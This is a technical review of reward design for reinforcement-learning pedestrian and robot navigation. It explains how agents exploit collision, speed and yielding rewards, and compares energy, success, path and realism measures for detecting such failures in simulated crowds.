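Designers have tried adding penalties for what the reward leaves out. Kabir and Mysorewala list separate penalties for hitting different kinds of people, as well as penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians or between people who are interacting. *SINRL* (2025) describes a reward with two penalties for each person near the robot, one for entering their personal space and one for the difference between their speed and the robot's.

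The speed penalty creates a new problem if its formula compares speeds without directions, as its notation suggests. A robot that stops to let someone pass at 1.33 m/s is then penalized for the full difference in speed, while one that walks straight at that person at 1.33 m/s incurs no speed penalty. The comfortable-speed term has the same flaw.

A more detailed reward can also make navigation worse. Gil and Sanfeliu replaced the zeros in the short reward with a small reward based on the social force model, which favoured moving towards the goal at the preferred velocity. They also changed the shape of the closeness penalty. The success rate fell from 96–97% to 86%, or to 91% when they added a small penalty for arriving late. They trained most versions only once and didn't measure whether the robot moved more naturally.

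### Colliding on purpose

In many robot simulators, a collision ends the episode. A robot that is likely to keep losing reward can then limit the loss by hitting something.

In *Imagined Potential Games*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one agent by reinforcement learning in hallways so narrow that only one agent could pass at a time. The other agents planned their own movements and could back up to let it through. The learning agent earned reward for reducing the square of its distance to the goal, lost reward for accelerating and turning, and received a large reward on arrival. When the collision penalty was too small, the agent chose to collide, because yielding often meant backing out of the hallway and every step backwards brought a large negative reward.

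Because the distance is squared, an agent loses more by backing up when it is far from the goal. Retreating from 6 to 8 metres loses it 8² − 6² = 28 before discounting, compared with 2 under the plain distance. The next table shows an agent 6 metres from its goal that moves at 1 m/s in 0.1-second steps, with γ = 0.99. It leaves out the penalties for acceleration and turning.

| What the agent does | Discounted return |
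| --- | --- |
| Collides at once | 0, minus the collision penalty |
| Backs up 2 metres and gets no further | −25 |
| Backs up 2 metres, waits 3 seconds, then walks to the goal | 5, plus the arrival reward |

Yielding is better than colliding if the agent already knows how to get through the hallway. If it has learned to back up but not to set off again, colliding is better unless the penalty exceeds 25. Sun and colleagues report that agents took a long time to learn to reach the goal after learning to yield, so many of them would not yet have learned to set off again. The deliberate collision in this example is therefore a training failure, although a longer wait or a small arrival reward could turn it into reward hacking.

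Raising the penalty caused the opposite problem. Agents kept so far from the walls that they never entered the hallway, even though their goal was at the other end.

#### A minimum reward for staying alive

Sun and colleagues' solution was to give the agent a reward of at least 0.01 per step as long as it had not collided. (The printed formula takes the smaller of 0.01 and the ordinary reward, which would make 0.01 a maximum, but the text clearly describes a minimum.) The agent then no longer gains anything by ending the episode.

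A floor like this can reward delay. The direct effect is small, because an agent that stands still forever collects 0.01 per step, a discounted total of only 1 with γ = 0.99. The larger effect is that the agent is not penalized for retreating but still earns the full reward for each step forward. The same loophole made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles.

If we again ignore the penalties for acceleration and turning, the same agent earns about 30 for progress by walking straight to a goal 6 metres away. Pacing one metre forward and one metre back earns about 58 if the episode never ends, compared with about 6 without the floor. The arrival reward would have to be above about 50 for arriving to be the better choice. A time limit reduces the gain from pacing, and so would a low maximum on the reward per step. Sun and colleagues mention setting a maximum but don't give its value.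 They don't report any pacing, so this is a weakness in the formula rather than something they observed.

#### Letting the episode continue

The alternative is to let the episode continue after a collision. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that had to reach a goal among pillars, with a small penalty for every step. When collisions ended the episode, a policy without an added safety term ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes. The paper treats this as a failure to learn. The result is also consistent with the policy learning to collide early to avoid further step penalties, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. They instead let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty of 0.2 per step.

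Kwiatkowski and colleagues' simulations also continue after a collision, so their agents can't avoid later penalties by colliding. Where a collision does end the episode, its penalty has to exceed everything the agent could save by colliding. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* sets the collision penalty at 120, far more than a pedestrian could lose by taking its time. But the reward also includes a penalty of 3 whenever a vehicle comes within 3 metres. If this applies at every step of a tenth of a second, four seconds beside a car add up to the same penalty as being run over. The proximity penalty is the same when the car has stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

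### How large should the penalty be?

A collision penalty can help agents navigate even when realistic physics already slows those that bump into each other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) varied the penalty for 12 agents crossing a circle and kept the rest of the reward fixed. A penalty of about 0.05 per step worked best, and agents then reached their goals reliably. They navigated worse with much smaller or larger penalties.

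This penalty is mild. An agent walking at 1.33 m/s earns 0.11 per step for progress, so it still gains reward while brushing past someone, as long as it keeps moving. The best penalty also depends on the scene. In a crossing with 50 agents, energy use and collisions changed as expected for penalties up to 1, well below the 20 that left most agents standing still. Both experiments measured success and efficiency, so they don't show which penalty makes a crowd look most natural.

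A contact penalty gives an agent no feedback until it collides. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), on robots in dense crowds, notes that collisions are rare but critical events in training and that large penalties for them can encourage freezing. It adds a shaping term based on a potential that falls as the robot enters people's personal space. The robot loses reward as it approaches someone and regains it as it moves away, so it gets feedback well before any contact. Because the losses and gains largely cancel, the term adds little lasting preference for keeping a distance, and a designer who wants agents to stay further apart still needs an ordinary distance penalty.

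Another option is to make the required distance depend on speed. Sun and colleagues found that even their planning agents, which did not learn, could block each other in a hallway because the penalty for closeness far outweighed the penalty for not arriving. They shortened the safety distance when traffic was slow. In 100 random hallway scenes with three agents, all agents succeeded with this adjustment and 97% without it. The gain is small, but the adjustment addresses a real defect of fixed distances, since people who stand comfortably side by side in a queue would not want someone to run past them at the same distance.

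### Rushing in front of a moving car

In the moving-car scene, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023) found that agents rewarded for progress and penalised for speeding rushed past in front of the car, while agents trained on energy use and a guiding potential waited or walked behind it.

The two rewards can lead to different choices, as in this invented example. An agent is 10 metres from its goal, and a car will block the direct path for five seconds. The agent can wait and then walk at 1.33 m/s, or take a 16-metre route around the front of the car, running at 1.8 m/s. Both rewards give 3.35 per metre of progress. The speeding penalty is the square of the excess speed, with a weight of 1, and γ is 0.99 per tenth of a second.

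| What the agent does | Progress and speeding penalty | Energy and guiding potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs around the front | 20.9 | −14.9 |
| Waits, then walks | 14.2 | −8.8 |

Under the first reward, running loses very little reward, while waiting delays all the progress rewards, which discounting then shrinks. Without discounting, waiting would earn slightly more than running. Under the energy reward, walking straight to the goal at the comfortable speed earns zero at every step, so postponing it loses nothing. The agent loses reward only while standing, and it loses less that way than by running an extra 6 metres. The figures leave out the arrival reward, which would have to be nearly 50 to make running better under the energy reward.

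Switching from the speeding penalty to the energy reward partway through training closed only part of the gap between them. The main curriculum ended with an Energy+ score of 110.95, compared with 119.72 for the speeding penalty alone and 85.05 for direct energy training (lower is better). If an agent has learned to run in front of a car, slowing down a little would leave it in the car's path when the car arrived, so it can't easily improve without giving up the whole manoeuvre.

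However, the 26-point gap overstates the effect of rushing, because the curriculum's second stage also included a penalty for not finishing, which direct training did not. Without that penalty, the curriculum came within about 11 points of direct training. Direct training could also score poorly. It scored 108.32 with the plain energy formula, which ignores acceleration.

### Crowds that learn together

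When all agents learn at the same time, their movement also looks unnatural because they avoid each other too well. In the 2022 circle scenes, the best agents crossed in almost perfectly symmetrical curves, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues thought looked too choreographed to pass for human behaviour.

The training set-up probably explains this. All agents share one policy, and agents on a circle are in nearly the same situation. If the policy responds to an approaching neighbour by veering right, everyone veers right and the whole crowd rotates. Each agent has also trained for thousands of episodes only with copies of itself, so its neighbours behave as they did in training. Strangers in a station have no shared policy, so they hesitate, misjudge each other and sometimes step into each other's path.

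Agents that sensed their surroundings through rays generally performed worse than those that received their neighbours' positions directly. The ray-sensing agents never achieved the symmetrical crossing, but the researchers thought their more varied paths looked more realistic. The researchers did not measure the symmetry or ask viewers to rate the crowds.

The choreographed crossing is reward hacking by the test used for the looping pedestrian if it earns more reward than a hesitant human crossing would, which seems likely. But every reward term works as intended, so there is no single faulty term to repair, and more training makes the movement less human. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that any reward that doesn't explicitly favour human-like movement will tend to produce such paths. They accept that a weaker network might make the movement look more believable in the short term, but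 they would prefer a more deliberate solution.

One solution is to give agents human limitations. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* does this for one pedestrian and one driver who learn together. In the versions with motor constraints, the pedestrian is penalized for changing walking speed and can change it only at the start of each step, since people can't adjust their pace in mid-stride. Another solution is to vary the agents. Sun and colleagues gave their planning agents randomly chosen parameters because identical agents in symmetrical positions tended to block each other, each waiting for the other to move. Random differences would also disturb a learned roundabout, although agents can learn to allow for differences they can observe.

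How aggressively an agent behaves also depends on the agents it trains with. Sun and colleagues' learning agent became more aggressive during training because the planning agents around it reliably yielded. Zhou and colleagues make the robot invisible to their simulated pedestrians so that it doesn't learn to force them to give way.

### A reward for yielding

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, reward the robot directly for giving way. They define a zone in front of it, 1.5 metres deep and 90 degrees wide. When someone enters the zone, the formula calculates an urgency u, which rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the robot's centre. At each step of 0.15 seconds, the robot then receives:

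- 0.1u if it is moving at 0.1 m/s or less
- −0.1uv if it is moving faster, where v is its speed

The robot normally earns up to 0.02 per step for speed, which would discourage it from stopping, so the designers switch off the speed reward while anyone is in the zone. For a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s, this matters most near the edge of the zone, because the yielding reward would outweigh the speed reward anyway when the person is closer than about 1.35 metres. The robot still earns a reward for progress towards the goal, which gives it a reason to keep moving.

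Rewarding a robot for stopping could also teach it to stay stopped. With someone 0.75 metres ahead, a stationary robot gains 0.05 per step for yielding and loses 0.02 for time. If it stood in front of a motionless group for a whole episode of 500 steps, it would gain 15, then lose 9 for running out of time. The total of 6 is well below the average of 18 to 20 per episode that the better policies reached in training. Parking in front of people is therefore a poor strategy under these weights, and in tests the best policy ran out of time in only 0.7% of episodes.

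The collision penalties contain a loophole. The robot receives a penalty of 50 for hitting a person in its frontal zone while moving, but only 3.5 for any other contact with a person, on the assumption that it could not have prevented it. Both end the episode, so a robot about to run out of time, which carries a penalty of 9, would do better to brush against someone just outside its frontal zone. Such collisions ended only 0.9% of test episodes, so the robot doesn't seem to have learned to do this.

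The best policy reached its goal in 95.1% of episodes and stopped in 32.4% of the steps when someone was in the zone. Policies trained on the same reward with two other learning algorithms stopped in only 14.8% and 5.2% of those steps. A conventional planner, which used no learned reward, stopped in 64.5% of them but ran out of time in 20.1% of episodes. Vaglio and colleagues point out that a robot that freezes near people gets credit for yielding, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. They report no robot trained without the yielding term, so it is unclear how much of the stopping came from that term and how much from the heavy penalty for hitting someone.

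## Can an energy score expose reward hacking?

An energy score can expose agents that circle, weave or run, because these use more energy than walking directly at a comfortable speed. It misses agents that never move, and with a short time limit it gives them the best score.

### Why the score must not depend on the weights

An agent that exploits a loophole in the reward gets a high return, so the return can't reveal the loophole. Returns also aren't comparable between crowds trained with different weights. Suppose an agent spends ten steps in contact with other people. This lowers its return by 0.5 if the collision penalty is 0.05 per step and by 200 if the penalty is 20, even though the agent moves in the same way.

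Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) therefore used two kinds of measure that don't depend on the reward weights: a raw figure for each reward term, such as the number of collisions, and the mean energy use of all agents, calculated from the walking formula.

Raw figures show which aspect of the behaviour changed, but they come in different units. If one crowd collides less and another arrives sooner, someone has to decide which matters more. Energy use combines speed, distance and time in a single number, and its coefficients come from measurements of people, not from the designer. But it has no term for collisions or for arriving.

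Combining the raw figures with hand-set weights brings back the original problem. Zhou and colleagues rate robot controllers with a score that is 40% safety, 25% success, 15% comfort, 12% path quality and 8% efficiency. In simulations with five pedestrians, a controller based on the social force model scored 0.791, although it reached its goal in 59.8% of episodes and ran out of time in 38.8%. A controller based on reciprocal collision avoidance reached its goal in 95.7% of episodes and scored 0.790. The first controller collided less often (1.4% against 4.3%), and under these weights that offset its lower success rate.

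### Where energy and reward disagree

The 1,800 training runs in the 2022 study show that energy use and reward can diverge. Kwiatkowski and colleagues combined four ways of moving with three ways of observing, and tested 150 sets of training parameters for each of the twelve combinations. In every run, 12 agents crossed a circle with a 4-metre radius. The researchers then compared the five best parameter sets for each combination.

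Agents generally earned the most reward when they observed the scene relative to their own position and heading. This included agents that set their velocity directly along two fixed axes, but those agents used the least energy when they observed the scene in fixed map coordinates.

All the runs used the same reward weights, so the weights can't have caused the difference. The study doesn't trace the cause, but the two rankings can easily diverge, as shown by an invented example with the study's weights and an 8-metre walk without collisions.

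| How the agent walks | Return, undiscounted | Energy use (J/kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal at 1 m/s | −6.2 | 27.9 |
| Along a path 10% longer, at 1.33 m/s | 17.6 | 29.5 |

The speed term subtracts about 0.25 from the slow walker's reward at every step, while the energy formula changes little near the comfortable speed. The detour barely lowers the reward but uses 10% more energy. A discrepancy like this gives the designer a reason to look at the paths, though it doesn't establish which number is right.

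### Standing still as the most efficient crowd

The energy score failed outright in the 50-agent crossing, where a collision penalty of 20 left most agents standing still. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) expected navigation to get worse at that penalty, and the success rate did fall, but energy use was the lowest of all the settings they tried.

The two corridors in this scene are 20 metres long. Walking that far at the comfortable speed takes 15 seconds and uses about 67 joules per kilogram. Standing still for 16.7 seconds (200 time steps of a twelfth of a second) uses about 37. Anyone who judged the crowd by energy alone would conclude that the agents had nearly halved their effort.

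The 200-step limit comes from the study's one-agent calculation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the limit in the crossing only as "relatively short", but its exact value matters little because the break-even limit for a 20-metre walk is about 30 seconds.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by testing the crowd with a longer time limit than the one used in training. Over 60 seconds, a stationary agent uses 134 joules per kilogram, twice as much as one that walks to its goal. This comparison assumes that the energy count stops when an agent arrives. If agents that have arrived keep adding 2.23 joules per kilogram each second, those that never set off use less energy at every time limit.

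#### When only half the crowd moves

Other design choices in the same scene produced the half-stationary crowds, in which one group walks and the other never moves. Their energy use was again very low, even though only 50% of the agents arrived. By the figures above, half the agents would use 67 joules per kilogram and half 37, for a mean of 52. That is 22% below the mean for a crowd in which everyone arrives without delay. The gap would be even larger in a comparison with a real crossing, because two moving streams have to slow down for each other.

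The self-driving cars that blocked a slip road to raise the average speed are a close parallel. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that this behaviour depended on the size of the policy network. Small networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the slip road permanently, and the average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting.

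In both cases, an average improves because some agents give up their journeys. Pan and colleagues also found that behaviour could change abruptly as the network grew. A score that ranked crowds sensibly with one network may therefore fail with a larger one, and the designer should repeat the other measurements after enlarging the network.

### What Energy+ repairs

Besides correcting for acceleration, Energy+ penalizes agents that never arrive, which moves stationary crowds from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2023), stationary crowds scored about 450 or more, compared with at most 111 for the best curriculum. A crowd in which half the agents arrived with a score of 67 and half never moved would score about 260.

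This penalty adds more than 400 joules per kilogram, as much as walking 120 metres at the comfortable speed. The figure doesn't come from any measurement of human walking, so Energy+, like a reward, includes a trade-off between arriving and saving effort that somebody had to choose.

The trade-off makes small differences in the score hard to interpret. In the circle scene, which has 40 agents, there is a 7.5-point gap between agents trained from the start on the energy reward with and without the acceleration correction. One agent that never moved could explain this gap, since it would raise the crowd's average by about 10 points. Slightly less efficient walking by all 40 agents could also explain it. A success rate is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

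Averaging the score over the crowd also hides rare odd behavior. Anyone watching the animation would immediately notice an agent circling for two seconds, but circling uses only about 4 joules per kilogram more than stopping, waiting and setting off again. If one agent in ten does this, the crowd's score rises by 0.4 points, far less than the margins of error of 8 to 9 points in the moving-car scene.

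Collisions affect the Energy+ score only by changing an agent's speed, so an agent that pushes through a group at a steady 1.33 m/s gets the same score as one that finds a clear path.

#### Independent of the weights but not of the terms

Energy+ doesn't change when a designer changes the reward weights, but it shares terms with some of the rewards it is used to compare. The best-scoring curriculum ended by training agents on energy use, with a penalty for not finishing. That reward is very close to Energy+ itself, so a good score is weaker evidence of natural movement than it would be for agents trained on a different reward. Sharing a term doesn't guarantee a better score, as the result with the acceleration correction shows.

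The same problem arises with Zhou and colleagues' robot reward, which penalizes the same change in curvature that they use to measure abrupt bends. Fewer abrupt bends in a dense crowd therefore show that training reduced what the reward penalized. Collisions also fell, which is better evidence that the robot navigated well, since both versions of the reward had the same collision penalty.

### Measures to use together

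Together, the six measures below can cover all these failures, which no single number does. Calculating each one from recorded positions and contacts takes little computation.

**Success rate** is the share of agents that reach their goals within the time limit. It needs to be measured in more than the usual scenes. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a robot among simulated pedestrians and then retrained it eight times, with and without one of its inputs. All eight policies navigated normally with one or more pedestrians present, but six stood still when the room was empty. The main tests could not have revealed this because they used five, seven or ten pedestrians.

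**Collisions.** Malmir and colleagues' main policy timed out in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, a very good result on a measure researchers often use to detect freezing. But the share of episodes with a pedestrian collision rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues think the reward discouraged waiting, because it favoured forward motion and penalised a time-out as heavily as a collision.

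A collision count doesn't show who ran into whom. With ten pedestrians, the robot was moving slower than 0.2 m/s in 38% of the collisions. Adding a rule that stopped it whenever contact seemed less than two seconds away raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. The speeds of the robot and the pedestrian just before contact are therefore worth recording too.

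**Energy per metre of progress** is the energy used by the whole crowd divided by the total distance by which its agents got nearer to their goals. A straight walk at the comfortable speed gives 3.35 joules per kilogram per metre. Standing still raises the figure because it uses energy without making progress. The division should use crowd totals, because an agent that makes no progress would have an infinite figure of its own. In a building, progress should be measured along the shortest walkable path.

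**Path length divided by straight-line distance** is 1 for a direct walk and rises when an agent circles or weaves. The average should cover only agents that arrive. *CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots in crowds, averages path length over all test episodes, so a robot that stood still would improve the result. *HiCrowd* (2026) excludes only episodes with a collision, so a frozen robot's short path still counts, although the paper reports time-outs and freezing separately. An average over arrivals alone can still look excellent when only the easiest journeys succeed, so it should always appear next to the success rate.

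**Acceleration histogram.** *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) lists seven standard measures for robots in crowds, covering success, collisions, time-outs, travel time, path length and the space left to people. None of them would detect rapid changes in an agent's speed between 1.13 and 1.53 m/s as it walks straight to its goal.

Trembling would raise an agent's average acceleration, but so would other behaviour. With steps of a tenth of a second, this agent accelerates or brakes at 4 m/s² on every step while trembling. If it trembles for a tenth of its walk and is otherwise steady, its average is 0.4 m/s², which an agent could also reach by changing speed gently throughout. A histogram separates the two, because only the trembling agent has a cluster of values at 4 m/s². Calculating acceleration from velocity vectors instead of speeds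 also makes sharp turns visible.

*The Optimization Trilemma* (2026), a paper on coordination among many agents, warns that a low average cost can hide the fact that a few agents bear much more than the rest. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, can measure this unevenness. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the distances agents travel to their goals.

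Variation between agents reveals the failure more clearly in progress towards the goal than in energy use. In the half-stationary crowd, the coefficient of variation is only 0.29 for energy use, and the stranded agents use less energy than the others. For progress it is 1, because half the agents cover 20 metres and half cover none. Where goals lie at different distances, each agent's progress should be measured as a share of its own journey.

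Asano, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation*, measure delay instead, comparing each robot's travel time with the time it would need if it could ignore the others. The variance of these delays shows whether the same robots always give way. They calculate it only for episodes in which every robot arrives, so a crowd in which half the agents stand still would receive no fairness score.

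#### A worked comparison

The table below applies the measures to invented crowds that have to walk 20 metres within 200 time steps, each a twelfth of a second long. It uses the ordinary energy formula and assumes no collisions. Spread is the coefficient of variation of progress.

| What the crowd does | Success rate | Mean energy (J/kg) | Energy per metre of progress | Path length ratio, arrivals only | Spread |
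| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone stands still | 0% | 37 | no progress | no arrivals | undefined |
| Half stand still, half walk straight | 50% | 52 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Everyone walks straight | 100% | 67 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Everyone trembles between 1.13 and 1.53 m/s | 100% | 68 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Everyone waits for a second, then walks | 100% | 69 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Everyone weaves and walks 10% further | 100% | 74 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0 |

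Mean energy ranks the two failed crowds first and the trembling crowd ahead of the one that waits. Dividing energy by progress corrects the ranking of the failed crowds, but the trembling crowd still ranks ahead of the waiting one. Only the acceleration histogram would reveal this second error.

An energy score can help show when a low success rate is due to the time limit rather than the agents' behaviour. If the limit were 14 seconds, a crowd walking steadily at 1.33 m/s would have a success rate of zero and still use 3.4 joules per kilogram for each metre of progress.

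| Measure | Failures it exposes | Failures it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | Freezing, creeping, stranded groups | Odd movement by agents that arrive |
| Collisions, with speeds before contact | Pushing through people, colliding on purpose | A crowd in which nobody moves |
| Energy per metre of progress | Standing still, pacing, long detours | Contact, occasional loops |
| Path length over straight-line distance | Circling, weaving, detours | Standing still, changes of speed |
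| Acceleration histogram | Shaking, abrupt stops, sharp turns | Standing still, wide detours |
| Spread across agents | One group moving at another's expense | Any failure that all agents share |

The choreographed circle crossings from the 2022 study would probably pass all six tests. The agents reach their goals along smooth, efficient paths, and symmetry gives everyone nearly the same journey. A designer has to compare the crowd with real pedestrians to find out that people don't cross a circle this way.

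## How can simulated crowds be compared with real ones?

A designer can test how well a simulator predicts recorded paths, compare a simulated crowd's statistics with a real crowd's, or ask viewers which crowd looks more real. Each method exposes some reward hacks and misses others, and its results become weaker evidence once a designer trains agents to do well on it.

### Predicting recorded paths

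Guy, van den Berg and colleagues (2012), in *A Statistical Similarity Measure for Aggregate Crowd Dynamics*, measured how much random noise a simulator would need to reproduce recorded paths. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate everyone's state at one moment of the recording, in the form that the simulator uses. This may include things a camera can't record, such as where someone is heading.
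2. Let the simulator move everyone forward by one step.
3. Compare the result with the next recorded positions. The differences are the prediction errors.
4. Estimate how widely the errors are spread, use this to improve the estimates in step 1, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The score is the entropy of the errors, which grows with their spread, so lower is better. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve in two dimensions, with standard deviation σ₁ along the walking direction and σ₂ across it. If the two are uncorrelated, the entropy is

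ln(2πe·σ₁σ₂).

*A Human and Group Behaviour Simulation Evaluation Framework* (2017) reports that the evaluation used three sets of recordings, from simple scenes to dense crowds.

This measure could detect the choreographed circle crossings from the 2022 crowd study. Real people hesitate and swerve, so a policy that sends everyone round in the same curve would predict their next steps badly. But somebody would first have to record people crossing a circle, because the measure tests a policy only in situations that occur in the recording. Sun and colleagues note that close interactions are rare in recordings of human movement. If nobody in the recording had to wait at a blocked gap, the measure can't detect that an agent would walk in loops there.

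Another weakness of the formula is that it multiplies the two spreads, so a small error in one direction can offset a very large one in the other. In an invented recording, people walk both ways along a corridor at 1.33 m/s. A policy that always stands still is wrong by about 13 centimetres along the corridor in each tenth of a second, but perhaps by only 1 centimetre across it, which gives a product of 13. A policy that walks, but with errors of 4 centimetres in both directions, has a product of 16 and ranks below the one that stands still. Reporting the errors for each direction separately avoids this.

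A simpler measure is the average distance between a simulated path and the recorded one. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Next Step*, trained agents in scenes rebuilt from pedestrian recordings and reported average distances of 0.21 and 0.20 metres in two of those scenes, the lowest of the methods they compared. Large distances are harder to interpret. If a real pedestrian passed someone on the right and the agent passes on the left, the paths may be a metre apart but equally realistic.

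### Comparing the statistics of two crowds

A good simulation may only need to match a real crowd's mix of speeds, routes and densities, since it doesn't have to put each person where a real one was. *Continuous Locomotive Crowd Behavior Generation* (2025) defines eight measures for this kind of comparison. Four describe the whole scene, including how many people it contains and how densely they fill it. The other four describe individual agents: how they move, how closely their paths match recorded ones, how varied the paths are, and how often agents collide.

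Several of these measures use the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which the values in one distribution must shift to match another. Suppose real walking speeds follow a bell curve around 1.33 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. A crowd in which everyone walks steadily at 1.33 m/s is 0.16 m/s away from the real one. A crowd in which everyone trembles between 1.13 and 1.53 m/s is only 0.11 m/s away, so its speeds are more realistic by this measure. The movement measure in the 2025 paper also compares distances walked, travel times and accelerations, the last of which would expose the trembling.

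Path matching has to work in both directions, as in *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026). If the designer checks only that every simulated path resembles some recorded one, a simulator that sends everyone along the same popular route scores very well. Also checking that every recorded path resembles some simulated one reveals the missing routes.

Measures based on likelihood have a similar weakness. *Informative Scene Decomposition for Crowd Analysis, Comparison and Simulation Guidance* (2020) fits a statistical model to a real crowd and calculates how likely the simulated crowd's positions, times and speeds are under that model. An earlier version considered only positions, so it would have given a high score to agents standing still in the middle of the busiest route, where people are most likely to be. Including speed lowers the score of such agents.

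A simulator should be tested on different recordings from those used to tune it. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) divides the recordings of six scenes by time, trains on one part and tests on the other, then swaps them, which gives twelve tests. This shows whether a simulator has merely memorised particular paths, but not how it would perform in a new building.

### Density and walking speed

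People slow down as a crowd gets denser. To check whether a simulation reproduces this pattern, a designer measures the number of people per square metre and their average speed at each moment, then plots speed against density. Researchers call the resulting curve the fundamental diagram. The designer can use a curve measured from a real crowd as a rough standard, even if the real and simulated scenes differ.

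The curve could expose agents that walk in loops to keep up their speed around a crowded doorway, because they would still be moving at 1.33 m/s at densities where real people have slowed to a shuffle. In a nearly empty scene, the same loops would fit the curve because it does not include direction.

Averaging can also hide a failure. If half of a dense crowd stands still and half walks at 1.33 m/s, the average is 0.67 m/s, which could be a normal speed for that density. Plotting every agent's speed instead of the average would show two separate groups.

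Small test scenes provide little evidence about this relation. The corridor in the study by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) is 4 metres wide and 20 metres long, so its 50 agents have an average density of about 0.6 per square metre, although the density rises where the two groups meet. A designer who wants to know how a crowd leaves a stadium needs much denser tests. The relation also differs between cultures, so recordings from one country may be the wrong standard for another.

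### A realism score with 21 features

Cabrero Daniel, Marques and colleagues combined many of these comparisons into one score in *A Perceptually-Validated Metric for Crowd Trajectory Quality Evaluation* (2021). They interviewed six professionals from animation and crowd simulation companies about what makes a crowd look real, then sent a questionnaire to nine other experts. The responses led them to 21 features. Some describe a single agent, such as its walking speed and how much its direction flickers. Others describe pairs of agents, such as the time until they would collide, or the whole crowd, such as the relation between density and speed.

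For most features, the score compares each agent's value s at each time step with the mean μ and standard deviation σ in real recordings. The cost is

1 − e^(−(s − μ)²/2σ²),

which is zero at the real mean and approaches 1 for values far from it. The score averages these costs over all agents and time steps, multiplies each feature's average by a weight, and subtracts the total from 1. A perfect crowd therefore scores 1.

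A genetic algorithm, rather than viewers, set the weights. It repeatedly mixed and altered candidate sets of weights and kept the better ones, searching for weights that gave real recordings a score near 1 and unrealistic crowds a score near 0. The unrealistic examples included crowds simulated without collision avoidance and combinations of feature values that experts had rejected. Walking speed received the largest weight, 0.20, followed by flickering speed with 0.11 and collisions with 0.09.

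The weights limit how much each kind of behaviour can lower the score. The table shows the total weight of the features that each behaviour would affect most.

| Behaviour | Main features affected | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing still | Walking speed, difference from comfortable speed, path length, reaching the goal, density and speed | 0.34 |
| Shaking | Flickering speed, flickering direction | 0.16 |
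| Walking through people | Collisions, overlap of personal space | 0.10 |
| Wandering smoothly without arriving | Path length, reaching the goal, direction relative to the goal | 0.07 |

Real recordings that the algorithm had not used scored 0.92 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They lost about as many points as a crowd could lose by wandering around without ever arriving, so the score should not detect aimless walking, though it should detect freezing and shaking.

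One of the experts said that a collision looks better than an abrupt change of direction. If so, a heavy collision penalty in the reward can make a crowd less believable by forcing agents to swerve.

#### Testing the score on viewers

Cabrero Daniel and colleagues then tested whether the score agreed with people's judgments of realism. They showed 66 non-experts pairs of five-second videos and asked which looked more realistic. Both videos in a pair came from the same simulator, with the same scene, density and camera position, but their scores fell in different quarters of the range. Random guesses would have agreed with the score half the time.

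Viewers preferred the higher-scoring video 75% of the time when one video came from the lowest quarter of scores and the other from the highest. They preferred it 55% of the time when the videos came from the two lowest quarters, and between 63% and 68% of the time for the other combinations. The score therefore gives useful information about large differences in quality but little about small ones.

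Viewers also agreed with the score more often when crowds were filmed at eye level (72% of comparisons) than from above (64%). They agreed more often for dense crowds (70%) than for sparse ones (64%).

This validation doesn't cover the most important reward hacks. The videos didn't show the agents' destinations, so viewers couldn't have noticed if an agent never arrived. All the videos came from simulators with hand-written rules, which fail in different ways than trained policies do. The score is also meant for ordinary street crowds, without queues, groups or people running.

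### What viewers' ratings add

Viewers may notice something odd that no one thought to measure, so viewer studies are a natural test for reward hacking, which often takes forms the designer did not expect.

Hong and colleagues asked 20 people to rate crowds on seven-point scales for motion quality, naturalness and smoothness. The crowds came from a new method, a hand-written steering model and two reinforcement-learning simulators. One of these simulators, CCP, gives agents different personalities by changing their reward weights. Viewers gave the new method the highest average rating on all three scales. In the five test scenes, 66% to 88% of its agents reached their goals without a collision, compared with 28% to 63% for CCP.

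This is recent evidence that a crowd trained on hand-weighted rewards can look less human than an alternative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The new method starts from recorded human movements and uses images of the scene, while CCP does neither. Some of the baselines' mistakes, such as leaving a pedestrian crossing to cut across the road, probably came from what the agents could observe.

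Viewer studies are slow, so it would help to know which automatic measures predict their results. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) investigated this for a real robot moving among people. The researchers recorded eight scenarios, such as passing someone in a corridor, with three robot settings in each. For each of the 24 runs, they calculated 11 measures, including travel time, path length, total turning and closeness to people. Seventy people watched animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was and how well it avoided people in advance.

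The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the measures. They compared the two groupings using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. With all 11 measures, the index was −0.04, so the groupings agreed no better than chance. Respondents distinguished between the three settings in every scenario, so the ratings were not simply noise.

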